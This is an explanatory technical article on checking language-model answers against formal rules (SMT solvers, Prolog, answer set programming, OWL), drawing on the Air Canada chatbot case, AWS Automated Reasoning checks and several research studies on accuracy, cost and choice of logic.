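# Checking language model answers against formal rules: generate-then-verify question answering

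## What a generate-then-verify question answering system is

A generate-then-verify question answering system has two parts. A language model, the generator, writes an answer in ordinary language. A separate component, the validator, checks the answer against rules in formal logic, then approves it, rejects it, or reports what is missing or unclear. The validator does not write answers. The questions are typically about an organisation's own policies, such as whether a customer gets a refund or a borrower needs a co-signer. The right answers to such questions follow from written conditions, and wrong ones can cost money.

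A dispute in British Columbia illustrates how that happens. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced bereavement fare by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to an Air Canada page with the opposite rule, that nobody could request the fare after travelling. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied for the reduced fare six days after the first booking, and spent the winter exchanging emails with the airline.

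The case went to the province's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers (2024) rejected both arguments in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, because the chatbot was part of the website and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

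The Air Canada case illustrates a kind of error in which a company has the right rule in writing, its chatbot gives an answer that contradicts the rule, and apparently nothing compares the two before a customer relies on the answer. The case does not prove that a language model failed. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it ran, and *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, notes that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used artificial intelligence at all.

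### One question, step by step

The example from here on is the rule that full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible for parental leave. It comes from *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, part of the documentation for Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), a validator sold by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. An employee asks their employer's chatbot, "I work full time and I've been here 18 months. Can I take parental leave?"

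The generator answers, "Yes, you are eligible for parental leave." It may have had access to the staff handbook, or it may have guessed. The validator checks only the answer, so its check is the same however the generator produced it.

The validator already holds a rule set, which somebody prepared before any question came in. A rule set consists of rules in a formal language plus the variables they use. This one needs three variables: *isFullTime*, which is true or false, *tenureMonths*, a whole number, and *eligibleForParentalLeave*, again true or false. In SMT-LIB, a standard notation that puts each operator in front of the things it applies to, the rule looks like this:

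`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

The arrow means "if … then". If the employee is full-time and has more than 12 months' tenure, then the employee is eligible.

A component called the translator then restates the question and the answer in terms of those same variables, separating the premises from the claim. The premises are the facts of the case, here *isFullTime* = true and *tenureMonths* = 18. They mostly come from the question, though an answer can add some. The claim is what the answer presents as following from the premises, here *eligibleForParentalLeave* = true.

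The remaining step is to check whether the claim follows from the rule and the premises. Rules and premises *entail* a claim when the claim is true in every situation where the rules and premises are all true. With one rule, a person can check this by hand. The premises fix two of the three variables, which leaves two situations, since the employee is either eligible or not. If the employee isn't eligible, the rule is false, because its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. The rule and premises are therefore all true only when the employee is eligible. The claim is true in that situation, so the rule and premises entail it.

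Nobody could do that for a real rule set. Amazon's researchers got 1,968 variables out of one 274-page document. The job therefore goes to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold together and produces an example if they can. The usual way to test entailment is to give the solver the rules, the premises and the negation of the claim. If no situation satisfies all of these, the claim has to be true. If some situation does, it is a counterexample that a person can inspect.

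If the employee has 8 months' service instead of 18, the "if" part of the rule no longer holds, so the rule doesn't restrict eligibility. The employee could be eligible or ineligible without contradicting the rule, which makes the claim "you are eligible" possible but not entailed. Most people reading the handbook would still take the sentence to exclude newer staff. If the company does mean to exclude them, whoever writes the rule set has to add that exclusion.

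For the employee with 18 months, the verdict is "valid", Amazon's label for a claim that follows from the rules and premises. Other labels cover contradictions, missing facts and text whose meaning the translator could not determine. Something must then act on the verdict, and in Amazon's case it is the customer's own software. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes the service as working in "detect mode only", which means it returns findings and blocks nothing. The customer's software decides whether to show the answer, send it back to the generator for rewriting or ask the employee for another fact.

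### Which parts are language models

The generator is a language model and, in the systems described here, so is the translator. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, the research paper on ARc by An, Bayless and colleagues, also describes an earlier stage in which a language model drafts the rule set from the company's policy document. People can then inspect, test and correct the draft, but that step is optional.

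Unlike the language model, the solver has no training data and no weights, the learned numbers that make up a neural network. Given rules, premises and a claim, it computes exactly what follows. According to AWS's documentation, the translation step "may contain errors", while the solver's step is mathematically sound if the translation is correct.

The proof applies to the user's case only if the translation into logic is correct. Suppose the employee had written, "I've been here 18 months, the first ten as a contractor," and the company counts only time as an employee. The right value for *tenureMonths* is 8. If the translator records 18, the solver will return a valid proof that doesn't apply to this employee. Moffatt's chatbot raises the same problem. In logic, Air Canada's page becomes the rule that if the travel is complete, the customer cannot request the fare. The chatbot's reply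 supplies the premise that the travel is complete and the claim that the customer can request the fare, so a solver would find the contradiction immediately. But if the translator leaves out the words "already travelled", the solver won't find a contradiction.

### Why the check should not be another language model

One reason to check answers with formal logic is that the simpler option, an LLM judge, may go wrong in the same places as the model it checks. An LLM judge is a second language model that reads the policy and the answer and rates the answer right or wrong.

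Suppose, for illustration, that a generator gets 5 answers in 100 wrong and a checker ordinarily approves one wrong answer in ten. If the generator's mistakes are no harder than average for the checker to spot, the system approves a wrong answer about once in 200 questions. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, so that the checker approves six wrong answers in ten, the system approves a wrong answer on 3 questions in 100, compared with 5 in 100 without a checker.

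An and colleagues give an example in which two models make the same mistake. A park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee for the discount. Visitors may cover up to half the price with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value and come in blocks of five, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to the total the visitor spends. A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot wrongly says it is not.

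Without the credits, the answer looks right. The low-season price is $37.50, the discount lowers it to $22.50, the fee raises it to $32.50, and tax brings the total to $35.75, which is 35 cents more than the visitor has. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, did this calculation as judges and approved the answer. Both had considered credits but wrongly ruled them out, assuming that replacing a 40% discount with a 25% one could only make the visit more expensive. The price at 25% off, with the fee, is $38.125, but $15 of that can come from credits that cost $9. The visitor then spends $32.125, or just under $35.34 with tax, and can enter with six cents left. The solver did not rely on the judges' assumption. It returned one situation in which the visitor can enter and one in which the visitor can't, so the answer did not pass.

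This is a single example, chosen by the people who built the service. Both models date from 2025, and a newer one may well do the sum correctly. Still, both judges failed by relying on the same plausible assumption without checking further, so a vote between them would have approved the answer unanimously.

The solver's independence is limited, though, because it receives only what the translator wrote, not the original question. If the generator counts a contractor's months as employment, a translator that learned from much the same text is likely to do so too, and the solver won't catch the mistake. To guard against this, ARc has several language models translate the same passage separately and uses the solver to check whether the translations mean the same thing. When too few of them agree, the service reports an ambiguity instead of approving or rejecting the claim. This surely catches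 some errors, but it can't prove that a translation is right, since agreement between language models is what failed in the park example. Mistakes in the rule set are easier to guard against, because people can review it once, without time pressure, and every later answer benefits.

### From expert systems to Amazon's service

The rules are the oldest part of the design. In the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programmers wrote down a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, and a program chained the rules together to reach a conclusion. A person could inspect every step. These systems handled free text badly, so somebody had to enter each case in the right form. Language models can convert the text into that form. In Logic-LM and LINC, two research systems from 2023, a language model translated a reasoning problem into logic, and a conventional solver or theorem prover solved it. An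 and colleagues point out that most systems of this type translate the background knowledge and the question together each time, so nobody can check the rules beforehand.

*A Prolog Synergized Language Model* (Vakharia, Kufeldt and colleagues, 2024) describes ProSLM, a system built at the University of California, Santa Cruz, that keeps its rules in a standing knowledge base written in Prolog. In this programming language, the programmer states facts and rules, and the program answers a query by working backwards from it to known facts. ProSLM uses Prolog in two ways. Prolog can supply context before the generator answers. For the question "Is the pool busy?", it confirms that the pool is outdoors and open at that hour, infers that the weather matters, and passes on the fact that the day is sunny. Prolog can also check an answer after it has been generated, which is a small example of generate-then-verify.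 When asked about the campus, ChatGPT answered that the campus had three dining halls and named them. ProSLM broke this answer into four statements and marked two true (College Nine/Ten and Crown/Merrill) and two false (the number three, and Cowell/Stevenson).

"False" here means only that Prolog found no proof. Vakharia and colleagues warn that the statement may be wrong or the knowledge base incomplete. The Cowell/Stevenson result may well have a different cause, most likely a mismatch between the names in the translation and those in the stored facts, because in another of their examples the system uses the same knowledge base to direct a student to Stevenson for a Thai lunch. GPT-3.5 was both generator and translator, so the check was about as little independent of the generator as it can be in a system with a solver. The evidence for ProSLM consists of a few worked examples like these,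 with no error rates.

Amazon turned the idea into a commercial product. It announced a preview in December 2024, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)*. Bedrock is Amazon's platform for running language models, and Guardrails is its set of filters for their inputs and outputs. Amazon released the product generally on 6 August 2025, in six regions of the United States and Europe. In the launch notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), it advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". An and colleagues report a figure above 99% for a narrower measure, how rarely the system approves a wrong answer. The first version of their paper, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), came out in November 2025.

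Sydney became the service's seventh region on 16 June 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). A week later, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced tools that help customers improve their rule sets with less manual work. In late 2026 the service still handles only US English. It also needs the complete answer before it can start, so an application cannot check an answer while showing it word by word as the generator produces it. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026), Cook, who co-wrote the ARc paper, describes the service as filtering out unwanted hallucination "post-inference", meaning after the model has finished its work.

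Amazon has since applied the same kind of logic to what AI agents do. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, reported on 2 December that a separate service, Greenlight, had gone into preview. Greenlight checks each tool call (an agent's request to use an outside program or data source) against policies the company has approved. Unlike ARc, it blocks calls that break those policies.

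## Deciding whether a rule checker suits the task

Somebody has to write a rule checker's rules in logic and test them before it can check any answers, and this costs money. Whether the checker is worth the cost depends first on the rules themselves. It also depends on how well a language model does without a checker, and on whether the solver should check the model's answer or work out the answer itself.

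### Can a fixed procedure settle the rule?

Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Checking whether a disclosure went out in time takes only arithmetic on two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is *material* takes judgement, and two competent lawyers with the same file may disagree. The example comes from Rhodes's *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a study of whether language models can tell the two kinds of condition apart.

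Mistakes in this sorting have different consequences. If the firm uses code to check the "material" requirement, the code will pass any disclosure that mentions a conflict, and the firm will certify something that nobody assessed. Rhodes calls this over-claiming. If the firm sends the three-day deadline to an LLM judge, it pays for a model call to compare two dates. This is under-claiming, and it is easier to notice because the wasted calls appear on a bill.

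A rule set can also hide a judgement call. Suppose the staff handbook lets managers waive the 12-month requirement for parental leave "in exceptional circumstances". The person writing the rules can add a true-or-false variable, *exceptionalCircumstances*, and a rule that uses it. As with the contractor's months of service, the solver has to take the value as given, and that value will usually come from a language model reading the employee's message. The rule may still be worth having if a manager supplies the value instead.

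A company with one handbook can have people sort its conditions once, in advance, by whether code can settle them. Rhodes focuses on AI agents in finance, healthcare and law, which work under regulators' rules. By one count, US federal regulations contain over a million binding restrictions, and each rule splits into several conditions, or predicates. The obvious shortcut is to ask a language model which predicates code can settle.

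To test it, Rhodes collected 832 predicates from six sources: the EU AI Act, guidance from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, the rules of a working credit agent, a synthetic set, and two sets of clear-cut cases for calibration. Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B) had to label each predicate as either checkable or a matter of judgement. They produced about 22,000 labels across variations in the instructions and wording.

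Rhodes measured agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On the clear cases, kappa was 0.92 to 0.99. On the 231 predicates from the AI Act and FINRA, it fell to between 0.20 and 0.50, and the models made different kinds of mistake:

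| Model | Regulations: judgement calls labelled checkable | Regulations: checkable predicates labelled judgement | Credit agent's rules: judgement calls labelled checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulations and the least cautious on the agent's rules, so a firm can't assume that a model that is cautious on one kind of rule will be cautious on another. Rhodes attributes the difference to agent rules naming database fields such as *customer_consent_logged*, which makes them look mechanical.

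The disagreement is less random than it appears from the kappas. GPT-4o called 41 of the 231 regulatory predicates checkable, and Llama called 145 checkable, including 39 of GPT-4o's 41. Those two models apparently rank the predicates similarly by how mechanical they are but put the cut-off in different places. That doesn't help much in practice, since somebody still has to choose the cut-off, and on the agent's rules GPT-4o's list was longer than Llama's.

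Better instructions reduced disagreement between the models, but many of the labels they then agreed on were wrong. When Rhodes gave the models a step-by-step decision procedure with eight worked examples, the share of AI Act predicates on which they disagreed fell from 65% to 34%. Across both regulatory sources, the procedure turned 71 disputed predicates into unanimous ones, but the unanimous label was right for only 57.7% of them. Labeling all 71 as checkable would have been right for 74.6%. When Rhodes used eight different examples, also correct, the models reached agreement on a partly different set of disputed predicates and were right on 75.9% of those.

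Rhodes's own remedy is a procedure called COVER, short for corroborate-then-verify. When all four models call a predicate checkable, COVER treats this only as a nomination. A model then writes the check that the predicate implies, which consists of named fields to read from the record and a rule over them. The check has to pass four tests:

- It can't just hand the question back, as a check that reads a field called *isMaterial* would.
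- It may read only fields that the agent cannot write.
- Changing a field's value must be able to change the result.
- The result must hold when a fixed template rewords the record.

Predicates that fail these tests go to a judge. The second test excludes a rule that all the models tend to select: the agent must not set *customer_consent_logged* to true without explicit consent. The agent writes that field itself, so a check that reads it can't show whether the customer consented.

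This caution reduces COVER's coverage. The credit agent's rules contain 73 predicates, of which 49 are checkable. Unanimity alone let through 41 predicates, seven of them wrongly, while COVER let through 20, three of them wrongly. Precision rose from 82.9% to 85.0%, too small a difference to mean much with so few predicates, and the number of checkable predicates that avoided the judge halved, from 34 to 17. Rhodes acknowledges that COVER missed its target of beating unanimity's precision at similar savings. An earlier version, which admitted a check if it agreed with an LLM judge, did worse. High agreement showed only that the check could reproduce the judge's verdicts, not that the predicate was checkable.

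The study's error rates for the AI Act and FINRA are less reliable than they look. A language model assigned the "correct" labels, so the rates measure disagreement with another model. Kappa isn't affected, because it doesn't depend on correct labels. Rhodes also had one person sort 53 whole FINRA rules by hand. The models again agreed poorly (kappa of 0.34 to 0.48), but this time they all erred in the same direction, labelling 45% to 85% of the checkable rules as judgement calls. The finding that models err in opposite directions may therefore depend on how finely one splits the rules, or on who labels them. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 also date from 2024. Rhodes later added a small reasoning model, which called 92% of the agent's judgement predicates checkable, but nobody has yet run the test on the best current models.

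For somebody building a question answering system, it is sensible to have people decide which conditions a solver can check, one condition at a time. Splitting the rules seems to help a lot. The human annotator found only 20 of the 53 whole rules checkable, whereas model-assigned labels marked about two-thirds of the separate regulatory predicates as checkable. A rule that looks uncheckable as a whole may contain a deadline and a threshold that the solver can check, along with one condition that requires judgement.

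### Would a language model do as well alone?

The simplest alternative to a rule checker is to paste the rules into the prompt and let the model apply them. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes thirteen ways of coupling language models with executable rules, and the first step in its guide to choosing among them is to decide whether any are needed. The researchers built the catalogue and ran their measurements on a rule engine called FrameX. They fixed the designs and criteria before running the tests.

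The study's most useful result concerns how the number of rules affects accuracy. It simulated intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions and compared a reasoning model that had the rules in its prompt with a hybrid that kept the rules executable. The hybrid made no errors in 770 runs. The model alone decided at least 58 of 60 cases correctly in interviews of up to 48 questions, but only 39 of 60 at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96. Of its 50 errors at those two lengths, 45 were unsafe.

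The model alone did as well or better in other tests too. On a clean review of five documents, it was right in all 12 runs, at 0.28 cents a run against the hybrid's 0.72, and took a third of the time. In long interviews, the hybrid was no cheaper once the researchers included the discount that providers give on repeated input. In one test, the rules lowered accuracy. A small open model with 8 billion parameters extracted 60% of values correctly by itself but only 45% in the hybrid, which accepted a value only with a matching quotation from the source. The model was bad at quoting, so the hybrid rejected correct values. Any validator can reject correct answers in this way, and a count of only the wrong answers it catches leaves these errors out.

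Hybrids did better where the task was long or exhaustive, or the model was weak. A model at low effort, asked for complete lists drawn from 100 agreements, never got one exactly right, while the hybrid got 10 out of 10. A model with its reasoning switched off decided 10 of 30 conversations correctly on its own and all 30 in the hybrid. Handschuh and colleagues also recommend rules when a decision must come with a proof, when an agent must never take certain actions, and when changes to the rules must be tested before they take effect. These recommendations are based on requirements, not on findings about accuracy. For example, an insurer that has to show a regulator why it refused a claim needs the proof even if the model would have been right.

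These results carry over only partly to checking a chatbot's answers. The closest of the thirteen patterns is "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose", in which the model suggests an answer and the rules are used to accept, narrow or reject it. The researchers have not yet measured this pattern or six of the others. Their guide lists the interview results mainly under a different pattern, in which the rules determine the next question and the model works within that plan. Most of the tests also used invented protocols and a single family of models, and a stronger model would probably move the break-even point well past 64.

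Still, a checker probably won't make a strong model noticeably more accurate for a company whose leave policy has a dozen rules. Handschuh and colleagues found that when people asked questions in their own words, a model alone was just as accurate on easy cases, and cheaper. Whether to use a checker then depends on whether the company needs proof, or on how serious the remaining mistakes would be.

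### Should the solver check the answer or produce it?

If the rules are already in logic and a solver can compute what follows from them, the language model may not need to work out the answer itself. It could translate the question into logic, let the solver find the answer, and put the result into words. The 2023 systems Logic-LM and LINC work this way.

In *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), a language model first rewrites the whole problem in a formal language. For a puzzle about five books on a shelf, "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" becomes `blue_book > yellow_book`, with each position a number from 1 to 5. A solver then finds the arrangements that fit, and a last step turns the result back into an answer. If the solver can't run the translation, the model receives the error message and tries again. In *SatLM*, by Ye and colleagues, a model similarly writes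 constraints for a satisfiability solver, and *Logic-LM* adopts its notation for puzzles from the American law school admission test. *LINC* translates problems into first-order logic.

With GPT-4 as the translator, Logic-LM got 87.6% on puzzles about ordering objects, compared with 75.3% when GPT-4 reasoned step by step in words. On a test of simple chains of deductions, it scored lower than GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, 83.2% against 98.8%. The main weakness was translation. On the law school puzzles, only 32.6% of the translations ran, and 60% of those gave the right answer. When a translation didn't run, Logic-LM fell back on GPT-4's own reasoning, which supplied about two-thirds of its answers on that test. Retrying raised the share that ran to 39.8% but made those translations no more accurate, since error messages can reveal malformed logic but not well-formed logic that misstates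 the problem.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Logical Reasoning with Textual Entailment*, Sadeddine and Suchanek object to the whole approach, arguing that anyone who doesn't trust a language model to reason has no reason to trust it to translate into logic. In their system, VANESSA (2026), a simple parser breaks the text into logical pieces, and the language model only decides whether one phrase implies another, for example whether "is a fan of bread" implies "likes bread". A prover then tries to prove the statement in question and answers "yes" if it succeeds. If it fails, it tries to prove the opposite, and answers "no" if that succeeds and "unknown" if it doesn't.

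In one example, the text says that anyone who likes bread likes chocolate or cheese, and that people who like eating tomatoes hate even the idea of cheese. It also says that Lisa is a fan of bread and the biggest tomato lover the writer knows. VANESSA proves in 14 lines that Lisa is fond of chocolate. Only four of those lines depend on the language model, and a person can check those four at a glance.

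The results vary a lot with the wording of the test. A version of VANESSA with no language model, which only matches identical strings, was right on 88.3% of questions in ProofWriter, a synthetic test with little variety in its language. The best small model reasoning in words scored 64.7%. On FOLIO, which experts wrote in natural English, the same version of VANESSA was right whenever it answered "yes" or "no", but it found only 3% of those answers. Letting a language model match the phrases raised its accuracy on FOLIO from 36.1% to 50.5%, ahead of LINC's 34.1%, but one of the small models scored 64.0% when simply asked for the answer. LINC is ahead of this second version on ProofWriter (73.6% against 65.9%) and on one smaller test, so Sadeddine and Suchanek's figures don't quite support their claim that this version is consistently more accurate than LINC. All the models were small, so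 these results are weak evidence about larger ones.

### What wrong answers and refusals cost

Accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a design when some mistakes cost much more than others. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) assigned a monetary cost to mistakes. They used 100 invented cases from SARA, a test based on nine lightly edited sections of the US tax code. Each case asked how much tax somebody owes, and an answer counted as right only if it was correct to the nearest dollar.

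They compared three methods. In the first, the model read the law and the case and calculated the tax itself. In the second, it translated both the law and the case into a Prolog program, which Prolog then ran. In the third, people had already translated the law, and the model translated only the facts of the case, using the five most similar solved cases as examples. The third method resembles the situation of a company that already has a tested rule set. If a program failed to run properly or took longer than ten seconds, the system gave no answer.

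The price of a mistake follows US tax penalties. A taxpayer who overpays loses the whole excess. One who underpays by more than $5,000 or 10% of the true tax, whichever is larger, pays a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. Smaller underpayments cost nothing in this scheme, which is generous. A refusal costs $270, the average American's expense for filing a return. The average over all cases is what a company would have to charge per return if it covered its customers' losses:

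| System | Right | Wrong | Refused | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every case | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270 |
| GPT-5 calculates | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| o3 calculates | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3 translates law and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| GPT-4.1 translates facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |
| GPT-5 translates facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |
| GPT-4.1 translates facts twice, results must match | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40 |
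| GPT-4.1 calculates and translates facts, results must match | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143 |
| GPT-5 calculates and translates facts, results must match | 71 | 5 | 24 | $65 |

GPT-5 calculating by itself got three-quarters of the cases right and still cost slightly more than a system that refuses everything. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were almost equally accurate when they translated only the facts, yet one cost about fifteen times as much as the other. A few large errors can do that, since a single overpayment of $10,000 adds $100 to the average over 100 cases. For the same reason the estimates are shaky. The 90% interval around GPT-4.1's $248 is plus or minus $342. (In their discussion, Jurayj and colleagues credit the $16 result to a version that translates twice, but their results table gives it to a single translation and puts translating twice at $29.)

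The last two rows come closest to generate-then-verify, because the model gives its own answer and the system accepts it only if the solver reaches the same one. GPT-4.1's own calculations were wrong in 52 cases and its translations led to 8 wrong answers, but the two never agreed on a wrong one. With GPT-5, the system accepted five wrong answers, compared with nine when the solver answered alone. Checking therefore catches errors even when the same model does both the calculation and the translation, though GPT-5 evidently repeated some of its mistakes in both. It also led to many more refusals. At $270 each, these made checking more expensive than using the solver's answer alone for GPT-5, but cheaper for GPT-4.1. Checking would compare better if a refusal cost $20 because a clerk could look up the answer in two minutes. A company can do the same calculation with its own figures.

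*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on SARA with the human-written rules. The results partly answer Sadeddine and Suchanek's objection, since a model can evidently be much better at translating than at reasoning. GPT-4o computed the right tax in 10% of cases by itself, and in 82% when it only translated the facts and Prolog did the calculation. The advantage of using Prolog shrank with stronger models, to 6 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 1 point for GPT-5.1.

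SARA also has yes-or-no questions, such as whether a section of the law applies to somebody. These are closer to what people ask a company chatbot, and all twelve models did better on them without the solver. Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.9% alone and 86.8% with Prolog. Kordjamshidi and colleagues suspected that the models had seen the test during training, so they changed the figures in the cases, in the law, or in both. On yes-or-no questions that need arithmetic, GPT-5's accuracy without Prolog fell from 98% to 85% when they changed either set of figures and to 73% when they changed both. With Prolog, it stayed at 95%.

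Memorisation may not explain the whole drop. The tax figure proposed in many of the new questions is wrong by only 1% to 5%, which is hard to reject without an exact calculation. On questions that need no arithmetic, rewording the cases made little difference, and GPT-5 still outscored the solver, 90% to 82%. The solver is therefore most useful where answers depend on amounts, dates and thresholds, especially if these change, as prices and tax bands do every year.

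*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026), which covers three reasoning models on four sets of constraint puzzles, reports that models asked only to write the logic routinely solved the puzzle in their reasoning as well. The extra solving made no apparent difference to accuracy, and warning the models against it reduced it by only about a quarter. A company that adds a solver to save on model reasoning may end up paying for both.

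### Skipping the language model

Some questions need no translation before an exact program can answer them. *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen, 2026) describes a router that sends such questions straight to that program. The router runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, alongside a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters. It first reduces each word or symbol to one of 12 types, so "calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. A simple pattern-matcher, trained on 40 labelled examples with some help from the language model, then sorts the question into arithmetic, algebra, logic or word problems, and the router sends only the word problems to the language model.

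On 100 test questions, the system with a router was right 98.3% of the time. When the same language model chose among the same programs itself, accuracy was 58.7%. Part of the gap arises because the router's model had more room to reason about word problems. With a tight limit, the router's score drops to 78.0%. The logic questions are a cleaner comparison because the system with the router answers them without using the language model. It got all of them right, while the model choosing for itself got 59% and often failed because it never called the logic program. Exact programs answered in 1 to 11 milliseconds, while a word problem took over two minutes.

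The sorting was easy, though, because the questions came from three very different existing tests. Hand-written patterns also sorted them perfectly. Routing gets harder when the prose is more varied. In *SymbolLKG* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter model choosing among three solvers picked the intended one 86.0% of the time. Most customers' messages to a chatbot are more like word problems than formulas. But if a company can collect the facts on a form, with boxes for contract type and start date, it needs neither a generator nor a translator and avoids the mistakes they make.

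### What changes when the solver answers

Letting the solver produce the answer removes one source of error, because the answer does not depend on any reasoning by a language model. The system also does not need to extract claims from a finished paragraph, and the resulting proof is a proof of the answer itself. These are strong reasons to use the solver to work out a fee, a deadline or a tax bill.

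The most obvious drawback of using a solver to answer questions is that it can only answer those that the rule set covers and the translator can express. For example, an employee who asks about parental leave may also want to know how to break the news to their manager. A generator can answer both parts, and the validator can then check the part that has a rule.

Fluency is easier to recover, but a language model can make mistakes when it turns a solver's output, such as *eligibleForParentalLeave* = true, into a friendly paragraph. Handschuh and colleagues suggest having the rules insert exact values and quoted passages word for word while the model writes only the phrases around them. Their evidence for this comes from hackathon projects, and they warn that the model can still choose the wrong passage.

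A solver is more useful as a second opinion than as the source of the answer. If the solver produces the answer, one bad translation is enough to give the user a wrong one. If it checks a language model's answer instead, a wrong answer reaches the user only when the check also misses it. Handschuh and colleagues note that LINC and a model reasoning in words failed on different cases, which is when combining them helps. TPTP's *LLM vs. ATP*, a short design outline with no results, goes further by having a language model and a theorem prover each solve the problem and another language model compare the two solutions. The verdict then depends on a language model's judgement, which a validator with a tested rule set is meant to avoid.

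Checking is usually the better fit for a general company chatbot, because users ask about many topics and a person can take over when the validator doesn't approve an answer. The solver should produce the answer itself when questions are narrow and numerical and a refusal is nearly as harmful as a mistake. A company can do both with the same rule set. For example, a form could use the solver to calculate the length of someone's leave, while the validator checks the chatbot's less structured answers.

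## Choosing a logic for the rules

Whether the solver checks answers or produces them, someone has to write the rules in a formal language, and the same handbook sentence can lead to different verdicts in different languages. Suppose an employee with six months' service asks about parental leave and the chatbot replies, "No, you are not eligible." One validator may approve this reply while another reports that the rules don't determine the answer, even though both rule sets appear to match the handbook.

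The choice of language matters more when rules have exceptions. Suppose the handbook also excludes employees on probation. An employee with 18 months' service can be on probation, for example after moving to a new job within the company.

### One rule in three notations

In SMT-LIB, the rule and its exception look like this:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12) (not onProbation))
    eligibleForParentalLeave)
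(=> onProbation (not eligibleForParentalLeave))
```

The first two lines are the original rule with one more condition, that the employee is not on probation. The last line makes everyone on probation ineligible. Without the extra condition, an employee on probation with 18 months' service would be both eligible and ineligible, and no situation could satisfy the rules.

A logic program consists of facts and rules from which a solver derives further facts. This one is in answer set programming (ASP), a relative of Prolog:

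```
eligible(X) :- full_time(X), tenure(X, M), M > 12, not excluded(X).
excluded(X) :- on_probation(X).
full_time(ana).
tenure(ana, 18).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The first line makes any employee X eligible if X works full time, has more than 12 months' service, and is not excluded. The second excludes anyone on probation. The last two lines are facts about Ana. The word `not` means something different here than in SMT-LIB. `not excluded(X)` holds whenever the program has no way to derive `excluded(X)`, so Ana is eligible although nobody has said that she isn't on probation. Prolog works much the same way but writes this kind of "not" as `\+`.

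The Web Ontology Language, OWL, describes categories of things and the relations between them:

```
DataProperty: tenureMonths
    Characteristics: Functional
Class: QualifyingEmployee
    EquivalentTo: FullTimeEmployee
        and (tenureMonths some xsd:integer[> 12])
        and (not ProbationaryEmployee)
    SubClassOf: EligibleForParentalLeave
Class: ProbationaryEmployee
    DisjointWith: EligibleForParentalLeave
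```

The first two lines allow each employee only one length of service. Without them, a reasoner (OWL's counterpart to a solver) couldn't rule out that an employee with 6 months' service also has 18. The next four lines define a qualifying employee as one who works full time, has served a whole number of months above 12 and is not on probation. `SubClassOf` then makes every qualifying employee eligible, without implying that nobody else is. The last two lines prevent anyone from being both on probation and eligible.

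### Open worlds, closed worlds and "only if"

In SMT and OWL, anything the rules and premises don't settle is unknown (the open-world assumption), whereas in a logic program, anything the program can't derive is normally false (the closed-world assumption).

The writer of an SMT rule can also close off the conclusion by replacing "if" with "if and only if":

`(= eligibleForParentalLeave (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12) (not onProbation)))`

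Between two true-or-false expressions, `=` means that both are true or both are false. An employee who fails any of the three conditions is therefore ineligible. The wording of the rule and the choice of language lead to these verdicts:

| Facts given | Chatbot's answer | SMT, "if" | SMT, "if and only if" | Logic program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full time, 6 months | No | Undetermined | Entailed | Accepted |
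| Full time, 18 months | Yes | Undetermined | Undetermined | Accepted |
| 18 months, hours not mentioned | Yes | Undetermined | Undetermined | Rejected |
| Full time, 18 months, on probation | Yes | Contradicted | Contradicted | Rejected |

OWL gives the same verdicts as SMT. A writer gets the verdicts in the "if and only if" column by defining the eligible class with `EquivalentTo`.

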